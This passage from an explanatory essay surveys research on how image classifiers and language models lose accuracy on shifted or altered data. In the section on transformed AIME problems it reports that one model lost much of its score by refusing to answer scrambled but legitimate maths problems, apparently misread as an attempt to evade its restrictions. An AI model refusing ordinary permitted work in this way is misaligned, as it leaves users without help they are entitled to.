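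Miller and colleagues found that a network moved along the line, but not off it, when they changed its size, training settings or training time, or trained it on as little as 1% of CIFAR-10. Older methods fitted the same line, including nearest-neighbour classification, which gives a picture the label of the training pictures most similar to it.

This makes it possible to predict the error rate, but not the particular errors. On these datasets, models with equal ordinary accuracy also lose about the same amount of accuracy, whatever their design. That fits poorly with the shallow-rule view, which implies that some should lose much more than others. A defender of that view could reply that all the models lose similar amounts because they all use surface rules, and the line alone doesn't rule this out.

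### Why the accuracies line up

Miller and colleagues offer a simple model with two classes, $y = +1$ and $y = -1$. Each input is $y\mu$ plus random noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ in every direction. A linear classifier with weights $\theta$, scaled to length 1, then has accuracy $\Phi(\theta \cdot \mu / \sigma)$. The new source multiplies $\mu$ by $\alpha$ and the noise by $\gamma$, and also moves the class average a distance $\beta$ in a random direction $\Delta$. Substituting these into the accuracy formula gives

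$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{new}}) = \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{familiar}}) + \frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\,\theta \cdot \Delta$$

With $d$ inputs, two unrelated directions are almost perpendicular, and $\theta \cdot \Delta$ is typically about $1/\sqrt{d}$, or 0.01 for 10,000 inputs. The last term is therefore close to zero, so every classifier lies on the same line.

The argument holds only if the shift is unrelated to what the classifiers rely on. An attacker who knows $\theta$ would point $\Delta$ directly against it, making the last term about a hundred times larger. A natural shift can have the same effect if the new source happens to reverse a cue that the models use.

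The model also predicts that changing the pattern of correlations in the noise will disrupt the linear relationship. When Miller and colleagues added independent noise to every pixel of the CIFAR-10 test pictures, a line accounted for only 44% of the variation. When the noise had the same correlations as the pictures, a line accounted for 93%. The explanation is partial because it covers only linear classifiers and two classes, and its line always passes through 50% on both axes, unlike the line for ImageNetV2.

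### Estimating accuracy without labels

Drawing the accuracy line requires correct labels for the new data, which are often expensive. Baek and colleagues found a way around this. Their method uses the rate at which two networks give the same answer, right or wrong:

1. Run several networks on labelled familiar data and unlabelled new data.
2. For each pair of networks, measure how often they agree on each.
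3. Fit a line through these agreement rates, on the probit scale.
4. Use that line to convert each network's familiar accuracy into an estimate for the new data.

The method works because the agreement line and the accuracy line nearly coincide whenever the accuracy line fits well. For ImageNetV2, the agreement line has a slope of 0.972 and an offset of −0.274, so the estimate for a network with 75% accuracy on ImageNet is about 65%, two percentage points too high. A refined version also uses how often each network agrees with the others on the new data. The table shows how well each line fits and the refined version's average error.

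| New data | Fit of accuracy line ($R^2$) | Fit of agreement line ($R^2$) | Average error of estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 (a copy of CIFAR-10) | 0.999 | 0.997 | 1.1 points |
| ImageNetV2 | 0.997 | 0.993 | 2.1 points |
| CIFAR-10 with added fog | 0.995 | 0.996 | 1.5 points |
| Satellite pictures, later years | 0.998 | 0.995 | 1.3 points |
| Wildlife cameras in new places | 0.738 | 0.424 | 5.0 points |
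| Tissue slides from a new hospital | 0.263 | 0.226 | 5.5 points |

The last two rows show that where the estimate is poor, the agreement rates also fit a line poorly, so an engineer gets a warning without needing labels. The engineering view needs this kind of forecast, although it gives only an error rate.

Shared errors probably help explain the result. Baek and colleagues cite earlier work in which two networks that differed only in their random starting point agreed on familiar data about as often as each was right. Suppose both are right on 80% of pictures. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 4%, and they could agree on at most 68%. To agree on 80%, they must both be wrong on at least 10%, so they share at least half of their errors. The match between the two lines seems specific to neural networks. Random forests and nearest-neighbour classifiers lay on the accuracy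 line in the fog test, but their agreement rates followed different lines.

### Effective robustness

If a new training method raises accuracy on ImageNetV2 by three points, it may simply have raised accuracy on ImageNet. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, therefore defined *effective robustness* as accuracy on new data beyond what the line predicts:

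$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_{\text{new}}(f) - \beta(\text{acc}_{\text{familiar}}(f))$$

Here $\beta(x)$ is the accuracy on new data that the line predicts for a model with accuracy $x$ on familiar data. Suppose a network scores 80% on familiar data and the line predicts 68% on the new data. If it scores 73%, it loses 7 points instead of the 12 an ordinary network would lose, so its effective robustness is 5 points.

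A method can raise effective robustness without being useful. Suppose a network scores 88% on the original data and 77% on the new data, exactly on the line, and a robustness method changes these scores to 80% and 73%. Effective robustness rises from 0 to 5 points, but the network makes more mistakes on both datasets. Taori and colleagues call the change in new-data accuracy, here −4 points, *relative robustness*, and argue that a useful method must improve both effective and relative robustness.

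"Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification" reports tests of 204 ImageNet models. Developers had tried to make 86 of them more robust, for example by adversarial training or by training on photographs redrawn to reduce texture bias. These methods gave little or no effective robustness on ImageNetV2 and similar datasets. Effective robustness on ImageNetV2 was almost uncorrelated with performance under attack (−0.05) and only weakly correlated with performance on artificially corrupted pictures (0.24). Gains against attacks from adversarial training therefore don't automatically carry over to ordinary new photographs.

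There were exceptions. On one of two datasets of neighbouring video frames, adversarially trained networks had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points, but their relative robustness was −8.5 points. On paintings, sculptures and other renditions, one adversarially trained network had an effective robustness of 22.7 points and a relative robustness of 5.7 points.

The most consistent exception was more varied training data, but its gains on ImageNetV2 were small. A network trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes instead of the usual 1,000 gained 2.1 points, and networks trained on a billion Instagram pictures gained 1.5. A network trained on 300 million pictures from a Google collection gained nothing (−0.2). Networks trained on random subsets of ImageNet, down to 1/32 of its size, were less accurate but had the same effective robustness, so the amount of data from a single source doesn't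 seem to affect it.

Taori and colleagues also tested the networks on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen because a ResNet-50 had misclassified them. Networks less accurate than the ResNet-50 scored close to chance. This is strong evidence of shared errors, because weaker networks should have classified many of these pictures correctly if the mistakes had been specific to the ResNet-50. But among networks more accurate than the ResNet-50, each extra point of accuracy on ImageNet came with at least 8 more on ImageNet-A, so the errors that a generation of networks shared were not permanent.

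### Why CLIP left the line

The first large departure from the line came from CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million pictures with accompanying text from the web. Its accuracy fell by about 6 points from ImageNet to ImageNetV2, while most networks trained on ImageNet lost about 12. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, tested five possible causes:

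- *The amount of data.* The experiments with random subsets had already counted against this.
- *Text during training.* Fang and colleagues recovered the original captions, tags and titles of 463,622 ImageNet pictures. They trained some models on the pictures with this text, as CLIP does, and others on the same pictures with class labels. Both kinds followed roughly the same line.
- *Text during testing.* CLIP classifies a picture by comparing it with phrases such as "a photo of a dog". More than a hundred variations in the phrases raised effective robustness only by lowering accuracy, just as mixing in random guesses would.
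- *The contrastive objective,* which trains a network to give matching items similar representations and other items different ones. Networks trained this way on ImageNet alone had little or no effective robustness.
- *The source of the data.* Fang and colleagues trained a network on about 15 million varied Flickr pictures without their text, then taught it the ImageNet classes with labels from simple word matches in the captions. It scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the new datasets. A CLIP model trained on the same collection scored 37.9% and 19.9%. Both had similar effective robustness, well above that of networks trained on ImageNet.

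The last result is the most convincing because the effect appears with almost no use of language. Fang and colleagues conclude that the training distribution accounts for nearly all of CLIP's advantage. But their networks were much less accurate than OpenAI's, and OpenAI's training data are private, so their conclusion about the original CLIP rests partly on ruling out other explanations. They also don't identify which properties of the pictures matter, so an engineer trying to collect "diverse" pictures wouldn't know which ones to choose.

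### Whether the line is a ceiling

The line describes models trained on similar data in similar ways. A classifier can do better than the line predicts, since people are about as accurate on ImageNetV2 as on ImageNet, and CLIP lost only half as much accuracy as ordinary networks.

Miller and colleagues used networks trained on ImageNet to classify pictures from CIFAR-10 and its copy, without any further training. These networks left the ordinary line and came closer to equal accuracy on the two sets. Similar networks trained further on CIFAR-10 fell on the ordinary line. Training on the familiar source therefore seems to cause part of the loss by tying a network to that source's peculiarities. The networks not trained on CIFAR-10 still did somewhat worse on the copy, so its pictures are probably also harder for networks.

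In practice, it was still hard to train a model that performed above the line. None of the 204 models that Taori and colleagues tested had large gains in both effective and relative robustness, and even training on 1,000 times more data left most of the accuracy loss. CLIP did much better but didn't eliminate the loss.

### Where the line breaks or reverses

The tissue slides in the table come from Camelyon17, a dataset for detecting breast cancer. Miller and colleagues found that models with 95% accuracy on slides from the training hospitals scored from about 50% to 95% on slides from a new hospital. The task has two possible answers, so random guessing would score 50%.

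Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) looked more closely at this scatter in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (ID and OOD stand for in-distribution and out-of-distribution). They took ten copies of one network, trained from different random starting points, and retrained only the last layer of each for one to ten passes through the data. In nearly every copy, longer retraining slightly raised accuracy at the familiar hospitals and lowered it at the new one. They then trained groups of classifiers with a penalty for relying on shared features. These covered a wider range of accuracies and made the inverse relationship obvious. Four of five further datasets also showed an inverse relationship, to varying degrees.

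Earlier studies could easily have missed this because many kept only models with nearly the best accuracy on familiar data, or trained every model for the same length of time. When Teney and colleagues plotted their results for a single training length and pooled all ten copies, the falling lines merged into a vertical band.

The example of cows and camels shows how a reversal can arise. Suppose a classifier follows the background on a fraction $q$ of pictures and the animal's shape on the rest. Shape is right 90% of the time everywhere. The background is right 95% of the time in the familiar data, but only 5% of the time in a new collection where most cows stand on sand. Accuracy is then $0.90 + 0.05q$ on familiar data and $0.90 - 0.85q$ on new data. Each one-point gain in accuracy on familiar data comes with a 17-point loss on new data, so the classifier that does best on familiar data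 does worst on the new collection. In the model of Miller and colleagues, this shift points directly against what the classifiers rely on.

Teney and colleagues can't say how common such cases are. They expect accuracy on familiar and new data to rise together under mild shifts, and larger shifts to break or reverse that relationship because more of the cues become misleading. Even where the relationship reverses, both accuracies can still improve. On Camelyon17, other methods that build in knowledge of the task beat all of Teney and colleagues' models at both the familiar hospitals and the new one.

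Wrong training labels can also reverse the relationship between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on new data. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained more than 400 networks on satellite images in which geographic region was a misleading cue. With clean labels, the two accuracies rose together. The researchers then corrupted each training label with a 50% chance. Among networks trained until they fitted every corrupted label, those that were more accurate on familiar data tended to be less accurate on new data. Among networks that stopped training earlier or had less capacity to memorise, the two accuracies still rose together, though less closely.

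The mechanism resembles the adding-up argument for adversarial examples. No sensible rule fits a wrong label, so a network has to memorise it using irrelevant features that happen to identify that example. The more of these features the network uses, the more their small shifts in the new source can add up and push it away from the correct answer. In a linear version of the experiment, enlarging a training set with noisy labels kept improving accuracy on familiar data but reduced it on new data, because there were more wrong labels to memorise. A 50% noise rate is extreme, but the result shows that more data can reduce accuracy on a new source if a network memorises wrong labels.

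### Failures that averages hide

Agreement between networks is a poor guide to their accuracy when they all use the same shortcut. Two copies of the background classifier agree on every picture, whether they are 95% accurate on familiar data or 50% accurate once the backgrounds are mixed.

*ODP-Bench* (2025) compared methods for predicting accuracy on new data and found this weakness in practice. The methods failed on datasets whose subgroups were based on a strong misleading cue. They did reasonably well on subgroups without such a cue, with average rank correlations of 0.64 to 0.79 between predicted and actual performance. Accuracy predictions are therefore least reliable in the cases that the shallow-rule view is about.

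Measuring how much errors overlap doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) studied panels of language models that judge which of two responses is better. Such judges tend to favour a response because of its position, and the study added items on which this bias favoured the worse response. The average correlation between the judges' errors fell from 0.22 to 0.08, which made the judges look more independent, but wrong majority verdicts became more common. A filter based on the original correlations did slightly worse than trusting the majority.

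Engineers can look for weak subgroups directly if they know which ones to check. *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (2025) added two artefacts to medical images and treated only one as known. Checking performance by the known artefact missed a much larger gap caused by the other, but an automatic subgroup search found that gap without labels for either artefact. *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* (2025) reports a possible early warning for groups missing from the training data. The further apart the groups lay in a pretrained network's last hidden layer, the more accuracy a model lost on the group it had not trained on. This gives some support to the engineering view, but someone still has to know who belongs to which group.

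### Same data, different failures

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) found that training the same network design twice on the same data often produces different failures. This counts against the pessimistic argument, which treats a failure pattern as a property of the design and training data. The paper calls a training procedure *underspecified* if it can produce many models that are equally accurate on familiar data. Training produces one of these models more or less arbitrarily, and which one it produces can greatly affect performance on new data.

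Researchers trained models for computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records. Within each field, the models were equally accurate on familiar data and differed only in arbitrary choices, such as the random seed, the number that fixes the starting weights and the order of the examples. The researchers then ran *stress tests*, which measure performance on particular subgroups, under particular shifts or after particular changes to an input. The results varied between models in every field, and some models that differed only in their seed had learned different shortcuts. Even if each model repeats its own errors every time, the models don't share all of them.

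D'Amour and colleagues contrast this with *structural* failure, where the most accurate model on familiar data has to use a misleading cue. Their example is a skin cancer network that relied on ink marks surgeons had drawn around suspicious spots. The ink carried information from the doctor's examination that wasn't visible in the skin, so ignoring it would have reduced accuracy on familiar data, and retraining with another seed wouldn't help. To tell the two causes apart, an engineer can train several copies of a network and run the same stress test on each. If they all fail alike, the cause is probably structural. If their results vary widely, the training procedure is underspecified.

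This may be compatible with the experiments by Shah and colleagues, in which every network relied on the same planted cue, because that cue was much simpler than the others. When several cues are about equally easy to learn, the seed may determine which one a network relies on.

Underspecification is partly good news for robustness, because the training procedure may already be able to produce a model that handles the shift well without losing accuracy on familiar data. But ordinary testing can't identify that model, so someone has to design a stress test for the relevant shift.

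### Chest X-rays from other hospitals

Hospitals differ in their equipment, procedures and patients, and these differences can show up in medical images. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, examined the effect on CNNs in a simulated pneumonia screening task. They used 158,323 chest X-rays from three institutions and compared performance on patients from the hospitals that supplied the training data with performance on patients from other hospitals. A preprint from the same year, *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models* (2018), warns that strong results at the training hospitals may not carry over to new sites.

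The preprint also identifies a likely shortcut within a single hospital. CNNs could classify portable X-rays as coming from an inpatient ward or the emergency department with 100% accuracy, and pneumonia rates differed significantly between the two. A network could therefore improve its score by detecting the department.

Such studies usually measure performance by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen sick patient gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen healthy one, with ties counting as half. Suppose a hospital X-rays equal numbers of ward and emergency patients, and 30% of the ward patients but only 5% of the emergency patients have pneumonia. A network that ignored the lungs and gave all ward patients one score and all emergency patients a lower one would reach an AUC of 0.72. At a hospital where the two pneumonia rates were equal, its AUC would be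 0.5, the same as guessing.

This is the sort of case the shallow-rule view describes, since the department doesn't indicate what is in the lungs. But the 100% figure shows only that the pictures contain the cue, not how much a network trained to detect pneumonia relies on it. Some of the loss at other hospitals could come from different patients or different standards for recording a diagnosis.

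A model can also perform worse on new patients from the same institution. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, studied a network that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays. Its AUC was 0.76 on the first set of patients and 0.67 on a second set from the same institution. The second set ended in January 2022, eleven months after the first ended, so changes in the disease, the patients or their treatment may account for some of the difference.

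## Language models on altered and unfamiliar problems

X-rays from a new hospital differ from the training images in many ways at once, so it is hard to isolate why a model fails on them. Researchers who test language models can write their own test items and change one thing at a time. They can also list in advance the items that a suspected surface rule would get wrong. If a model fails on those items and succeeds on the others, its errors were predictable, and the correct prediction is better evidence for the rule than an explanation devised afterwards.

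### Three surface rules for inference

An early test of this kind used natural language inference, in which a model decides whether a premise guarantees that a hypothesis is true. MNLI, a standard dataset for the task, contains sentence pairs from crowd workers. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) proposed that models trained on MNLI would learn three rules, each of which accepts some hypotheses that the premise does not guarantee.

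| The rule accepts the hypothesis if | Premise | Hypothesis it wrongly accepts |
|---|---|---|
| all its words appear in the premise | The doctors visited the lawyer. | The lawyer visited the doctors. |
| it is an unbroken run of words from the premise | The senator near the lawyer danced. | The lawyer danced. |
| it is a complete grammatical unit of the premise | If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist. | The actor slept. |

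Training on MNLI does little to discourage these rules. The first rule fits 2,158 training pairs and conflicts with only 261. A network may not learn much even from those 261, because in 133 of them the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, and the network could label these correctly with another surface rule that treats such a negation as a sign of contradiction.

McCoy and colleagues used templates to generate 30,000 test pairs, which they named HANS. Each rule gives the right answer on half of its pairs and the wrong answer on the other half. The team tested four models, including BERT, a leading language model at the time. All four were almost always correct on the pairs where the rules give the right answer. On the other pairs, accuracy was below 10% in most cases. Guessing would have scored 50%, and a model that merely found the sentences confusing should have scored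 closer to that, so confusion alone probably doesn't explain the low accuracy.

This is nearly the strongest evidence for a surface rule that one can get without looking inside the network. But the failures seem to have come largely from the training data. A model that receives each sentence's grammatical structure as part of its input did better on two of the three rules than two other models trained on the same pairs. BERT got 0% on pairs that swap subject and object, although separate tests had shown that it could match verbs with their subjects, which requires much of the same grammar. McCoy and colleagues also report that adding HANS-like examples to the training set made the failures less severe.

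The rules a model learns also depend on chance. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained 100 copies of BERT on MNLI. The copies started from the same pretrained model and differed only in the starting weights of the final classifier and the order of the training examples. They performed similarly on familiar data, with accuracies from 83.6% to 84.8%, and all 100 got the same 526 of 9,815 test pairs wrong. If each copy had made its 16% of errors independently, it would be extremely unlikely for all 100 to get even one pair wrong in common. Some of the 526 pairs are arguably mislabeled in the dataset, so a few of these shared errors may not be errors.

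On HANS, copies of the model scored between 0% and 66% on sentences with swapped subjects and objects. One copy followed the word-overlap rule every time and another usually did not, although they scored almost the same on ordinary tests. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes two groups among the copies, one that used grammar and one that treated a sentence roughly as an unordered bag of words. This variation is an early case of what D'Amour and colleagues call underspecification.

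However, the copies were reasonably consistent in five of the six main categories of HANS, and even 66% is only modestly above guessing. So the training procedure could produce a copy that didn't always follow the rule, but none of the 100 learned to handle swaps reliably.

### Errors predicted from the training objective

While the HANS forecasts came from a dataset, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) based theirs in *Embers of Autoregression* on the main task developers use to train large language models, predicting the next word of internet text. They argued that this training should affect how the models behave even on tasks where probability is irrelevant.

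One such task is decoding a shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the letter a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. The usual shift is 13, which people use on internet forums to hide spoilers. Each coded message has exactly one correct decoding, even if the decoded sentence is odd. In one test item, the right answer was "Sorry, Annathon writes to our Copyright Users." GPT-4 produced "Sorry, Annabeth writes to our Prophetic Users," replacing an unusual name with a common one.

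McCoy and colleagues explain such errors with Bayes' rule. For a given input, the probability of each possible output satisfies

$$P(\text{output} \mid \text{input}) \propto P(\text{input} \mid \text{output})\,P(\text{output})$$

The first factor on the right measures how well the output fits the coded message, and the second measures how common the output is as text. If the model had a perfect grasp of the cipher, the first factor would be zero for every wrong decoding, and the second wouldn't matter. An imperfect grasp leaves some wrong decodings with a little probability.

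Suppose the fit is 0.9 for the right decoding and 0.01 for a wrong one. The right sentence is favoured by 90 to 1 if both are equally common, but the wrong one is favoured by about 11 to 1 if it is 1,000 times more common. McCoy and colleagues claim only that a language model's behaviour should look as if it did this calculation, not that it actually does it.

The results matched the prediction. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a probable sentence and 13% when it was an improbable string of words. When it had to reverse a list of words, the figures were 97% and 53%. GPT-4 spelled 99.9% of 1,000 test words correctly, so poor spelling doesn't explain its errors on the cipher.

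Rare tasks were also harder than common ones, even when they were no more complicated. Both GPT-4 and the older GPT-3.5 did much better with a shift of 13 than with a shift of 2, which is about 60 times rarer in internet text. When asked to multiply 328 by 9/5 and add 32, the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, GPT-4 gave the right answer, 622.4. When asked to multiply 328 by 7/5 and add 31, which is not a standard conversion, it gave 457.6 instead of 490.2.

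GPT-4's errors suggest that it had partly learned the decoding rule but was biased towards common text. A model that ignored the letters and produced likely sentences would almost never decode an improbable string of words, but GPT-4 decoded 13% of them. Unlike GPT-4, a person who can decode one message by counting back through the alphabet can decode them all. McCoy and colleagues claim that some tasks are harder than others for language models, but they explicitly do not claim that any of the tasks is impossible.

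These forecasts are only partly useful to an engineer. A monitor could flag a rare task before the model answers, because the task is visible in the question. It couldn't flag an improbable answer until someone had decoded the message, and by then the model would no longer be needed. The errors are also easy to miss, because the model tends to replace odd text with text that looks normal. For example, GPT-4 decoded one message with a shift of 12 as a fluent sentence about the apocalypse, when the original said that something had not exactly been planned from the start.

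### Whether reasoning models escape the pattern

In 2024 OpenAI released o1, one of the first *reasoning models*, which developers train to write out intermediate steps before answering. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated several of the tests on a preview version in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*. On the cipher, its accuracy ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable. Both figures are far above GPT-4's, but accuracy still depended on how probable the answer was.

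The difference between common and rare tasks shrank much more. For example, o1 formed acronyms from the first letters of words with 100% accuracy and from the second letters with 99.9%. Scores this close to the maximum can hide a difference, so McCoy and colleagues made two of the tasks harder. When o1 had to sort lists in which every word began with "i", the gap between alphabetical and reverse alphabetical order returned. On the cipher task, o1 did about as well with a shift of 12 as with a shift of 13 on the most probable sentences, but worse on the others. It also wrote far more intermediate text for the rare versions of the cipher and acronym tasks, even where accuracy was nearly the same.

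The same forecast held for o1, which was trained differently, but its failures were much rarer. This counts against the strong version of the shallow-rule view, according to which losses should persist as training improves. But o1 still failed more than half the time on the least probable answers, so the result doesn't fully support the opposing view either.

Evidence on newer models is piecemeal:

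- *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) describes a trial of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, on the same kind of cipher. R1 decoded the message correctly, but its written reasoning kept returning to the worry that the result "does not make sense in English". When the task was to encode a message, its intermediate steps were right and its final answer was wrong.
- *CipherBank* (2025) found that models often went wrong on names when decrypting text. This is what one would expect if rare strings are harder to produce, though the benchmark wasn't designed to test that.
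- *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) includes a test of letter counting, a notorious weakness of earlier models. Across six models and 3,000 attempts, accuracy was 80.3% without reasoning and 99.3% with a high level of reasoning. Two Claude models made no errors in either condition.

None of these tests varied the probability of the right answer while keeping the task the same, so they can't show whether the gap between 47% and 92% has since narrowed. The letter-counting result shows that a well-known, easily predicted failure can nearly disappear. But that result rests on only five test items, and developers have had strong reasons to fix a failure this embarrassing.

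### New numbers in old problems

A model might also do well on a test because its training data included the same problems or very similar ones. If so, its accuracy should fall when the details change. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) popularised this approach by turning school-level word problems from GSM8K, a widely used collection, into templates with replaceable names and numbers. Accuracy varied between versions of the same problem and tended to fall when only the numbers changed. Adding one plausible but irrelevant clause to a problem cut accuracy by up to 65%.

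*Testing LLM Arithmetic Reasoning Generalization with Automatic Numeric-Remapping Attacks* (Barker, Lakha and colleagues, 2026) automates the procedure. In one example, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, for a total of 72. Another language model extracts the formula, $a + a/d$, and a program checks that it gives 72 when $a = 48$ and $d = 2$. The language model then proposes new values, 30 and 5, and the program computes the new answer, 36. The text changes to match, so "half as many" becomes "a fifth as many". The numbers stay small so that harder arithmetic doesn't explain any failures.

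They altered problems from GSM8K and from simpler collections, including MAWPS. The table gives accuracy.

| Model | GSM8K, original | GSM8K, altered | MAWPS, original | MAWPS, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS (120B) | 94.3% | 87.8% | 95.9% | 98.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (70B) | 83.0% | 80.6% | 88.4% | 96.6% |
| Gemma4 (31B) | 81.4% | 74.2% | 94.5% | 98.3% |

Barker and colleagues report drops of 12 to 26 percentage points on GSM8K, but their table doesn't support drops that large for every model. They altered only problems that GPT-OSS had originally answered correctly, and they measured every model's loss from 100%. DeepSeek-R1 and Gemma4 had not answered all the originals correctly, so the alterations did not cause all of their measured loss. Even GPT-OSS might have scored below 100% on a second attempt at the originals, if some of its correct answers were lucky.

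Comparing the original and altered columns directly has the opposite fault of understating the loss. On MAWPS, DeepSeek-R1 scored 8 points higher on the altered problems, probably because the selection had removed the hard ones. It dropped every problem that GPT-OSS had missed or that the procedure couldn't alter reliably. New numbers are unlikely to have made the problems that much easier. On GSM8K, the procedure kept only 732 of 1,885 candidates, and DeepSeek-R1's real loss is probably between 2 and 19 points. Scoring each model on the originals of those 732 problems would narrow that range.

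I think the result still counts against pure memorisation. A model that had stored the answers would have failed nearly all of the altered problems, but even the weakest of the three solved 74% of them. Something does seem fragile on GSM8K, where problems are longer and more varied in wording, and Barker and colleagues can't say exactly what. Some failures may come from truncated answers, and others from altered problems that no longer quite make sense, since the researchers checked validity mainly by automatic means.

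### New layouts for old problems

In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) applied 13 transformations to problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. The transformations change how the text appears without changing the numbers. Some reverse the order of the words, some lay the letters out in a zigzag or around the edge of a rectangle, and some interleave two problems and ask for the answer to only one. The prompt explains how to undo all but the simplest transformations, and a person with pen and paper could do so easily.

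The results varied widely by model. GPT-5.4 lost 3% on average across the transformations, and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 8%. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, lost up to 54%, and one of them, Qwen3-30B, lost 47%. The small losses of the two strongest models suggest that altered text doesn't expose a limit shared by all language models.

The open-weight models' failures were easy to predict. All of the models did fairly well when the changes affected whole words, such as replacing terms with their opposites. They did badly when the changes split words into separate letters, and some scored 0% on such tasks. Golikov and colleagues attribute this to *tokens*, the chunks of text, often several letters long, into which a language model divides its input. Separating the letters breaks up the usual tokens, so the model receives common words in an unfamiliar form.

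The strongest models had a milder form of the same weakness. Gemini scored 99% on the 2024 problems when the text ran back and forth across a grid in rows, but 65% when it ran up and down in columns, which puts neighbouring letters far apart in the input. Qwen3 scored 16% with rows and about 1% with columns. A regular failure of this sort is weak evidence about whether the model has learned to do mathematics by a surface rule, because it depends more on how the text reaches the model.

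Two other causes have even less to do with reasoning. Claude 4.6 Opus lost 52% on average, mostly because it refused to answer. Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety filters misclassified the scrambled text as an attempt to get round its restrictions. Each model also had a limit of about 32,000 tokens per answer, and any answer that reached the limit counted as wrong. Unscrambling the text uses some of those tokens, so a model could fail a problem that it would have solved with a higher limit.

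### When accuracy survives for the wrong reason

In the tests discussed so far, a fall in accuracy was a bad sign. But accuracy should fall if a change removes information that the answer depends on, and a model that keeps its score after such a change is suspect.

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, deleted every noun from pairs of sentences in MNLI. People find many of the resulting pairs difficult or impossible to judge. The study measures how much of a model's advantage over guessing remains:

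$$R = 100 \times \frac{s_{\text{altered}} - c}{s_{\text{original}} - c}$$

Here $s$ is accuracy and $c$ is the accuracy of guessing, which is one third on MNLI because it has three possible answers. For Qwen3.8-27B, $R$ was 63. Its accuracy was 88.9% on the full sentences, so its accuracy without nouns was about 68%.

Every model that answered without first reasoning kept between 36% and 72% of its advantage on MNLI. They kept only 14% to 29% on ANLI, a similar dataset whose writers had tried to fool strong models. Model size made little difference.

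The models may have memorised MNLI, which has been on the internet for years, or they may have relied on cues that remain when the nouns are removed. Crowd workers often used words such as "not" and "never" when they had to write a contradiction, and a simple classifier given only the hypothesis labels 54.3% of MNLI pairs correctly. To distinguish between the two explanations, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis built 368 new pairs from Wikipedia text that was written after 1 September 2026 and so could not have been in the models' training data. Some of the pairs imitate MNLI's style, and others avoid its best-known cues.

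| | Pairs in MNLI's style | Pairs without the cues |
|---|---|---|
| Share of advantage kept without nouns | 50–75% | 37–57% |
| Share kept with only nouns and verbs | 42–59% | 62–74% |

In the first row, all eight language models kept more when the cues were present. The second row is stronger evidence. Removing everything except nouns and verbs also removes cue words such as "not", and the order then reversed in all seven models tested this way. Cues can explain both the original pattern and its reversal, whereas memorisation can't explain a pattern in brand-new sentences.

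The study also tested the models on intact pairs without the cues, and they got 93% to 98% right. The models could use the cues when the sentences were damaged but could manage without them when the sentences were whole. So the result on damaged sentences, which comes seven years after HANS and uses the same dataset, gives the shallow-rule view less support than it seems to. Burgert and colleagues similarly argued that following a texture cue doesn't prove dependence on it. The new pairs are an imperfect control because two language models wrote the hypotheses, only one volunteer checked most of the labels, and the hypotheses are longer in the pairs without cues.

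Grok 4.7, the only reasoning model in the study, partly departed from the pattern. It kept nearly equal shares of its advantage on MNLI (43%) and ANLI (38%), but on the new pairs it behaved like the other models. Testing one model on 400 pairs per dataset isn't enough to conclude that reasoning reduces the use of cues.

The study shows that raw accuracy on altered problems can overstate or understate how much information an alteration removed. With the nouns removed from the MNLI pairs, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the same answer to 87% of them and, by raw accuracy, kept only 22% of its advantage. Correcting for its bias towards that answer raised the figure to 49%, so about a third of what looked like lost information was a shift towards a default answer. On a set of biomedical questions, models kept 64% to 89% of their advantage with *all* the evidence removed, most likely because they already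 knew the facts.

### The dispute over longer puzzles

The strongest recent claim that language models hit a ceiling comes from *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025). Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues tested reasoning models on four kinds of puzzle, which they made steadily bigger. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. Beyond a certain size, accuracy collapsed to zero. Near that point the models wrote less reasoning, although they had room for more, and putting a correct solution method in the prompt didn't prevent the collapse. The researchers took this as a sign that the models lack a general ability to follow such methods.

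Alex Lawsen replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which he wrote with help from Claude. The reply made three main objections:

- *Length.* A tower of $n$ discs takes $2^n - 1$ moves, which is 32,767 for 15 discs. At ten tokens a move, the list alone would need over 300,000 tokens, more than the models could produce.
- *Impossible puzzles.* In the river-crossing puzzle, some of the larger versions have no solution. With a boat that holds three, six or more pairs can't get across under the rules. The original paper had counted these as failures.
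- *Form of the answer.* Models that couldn't list the moves for 15 discs could write a short program that would list them.

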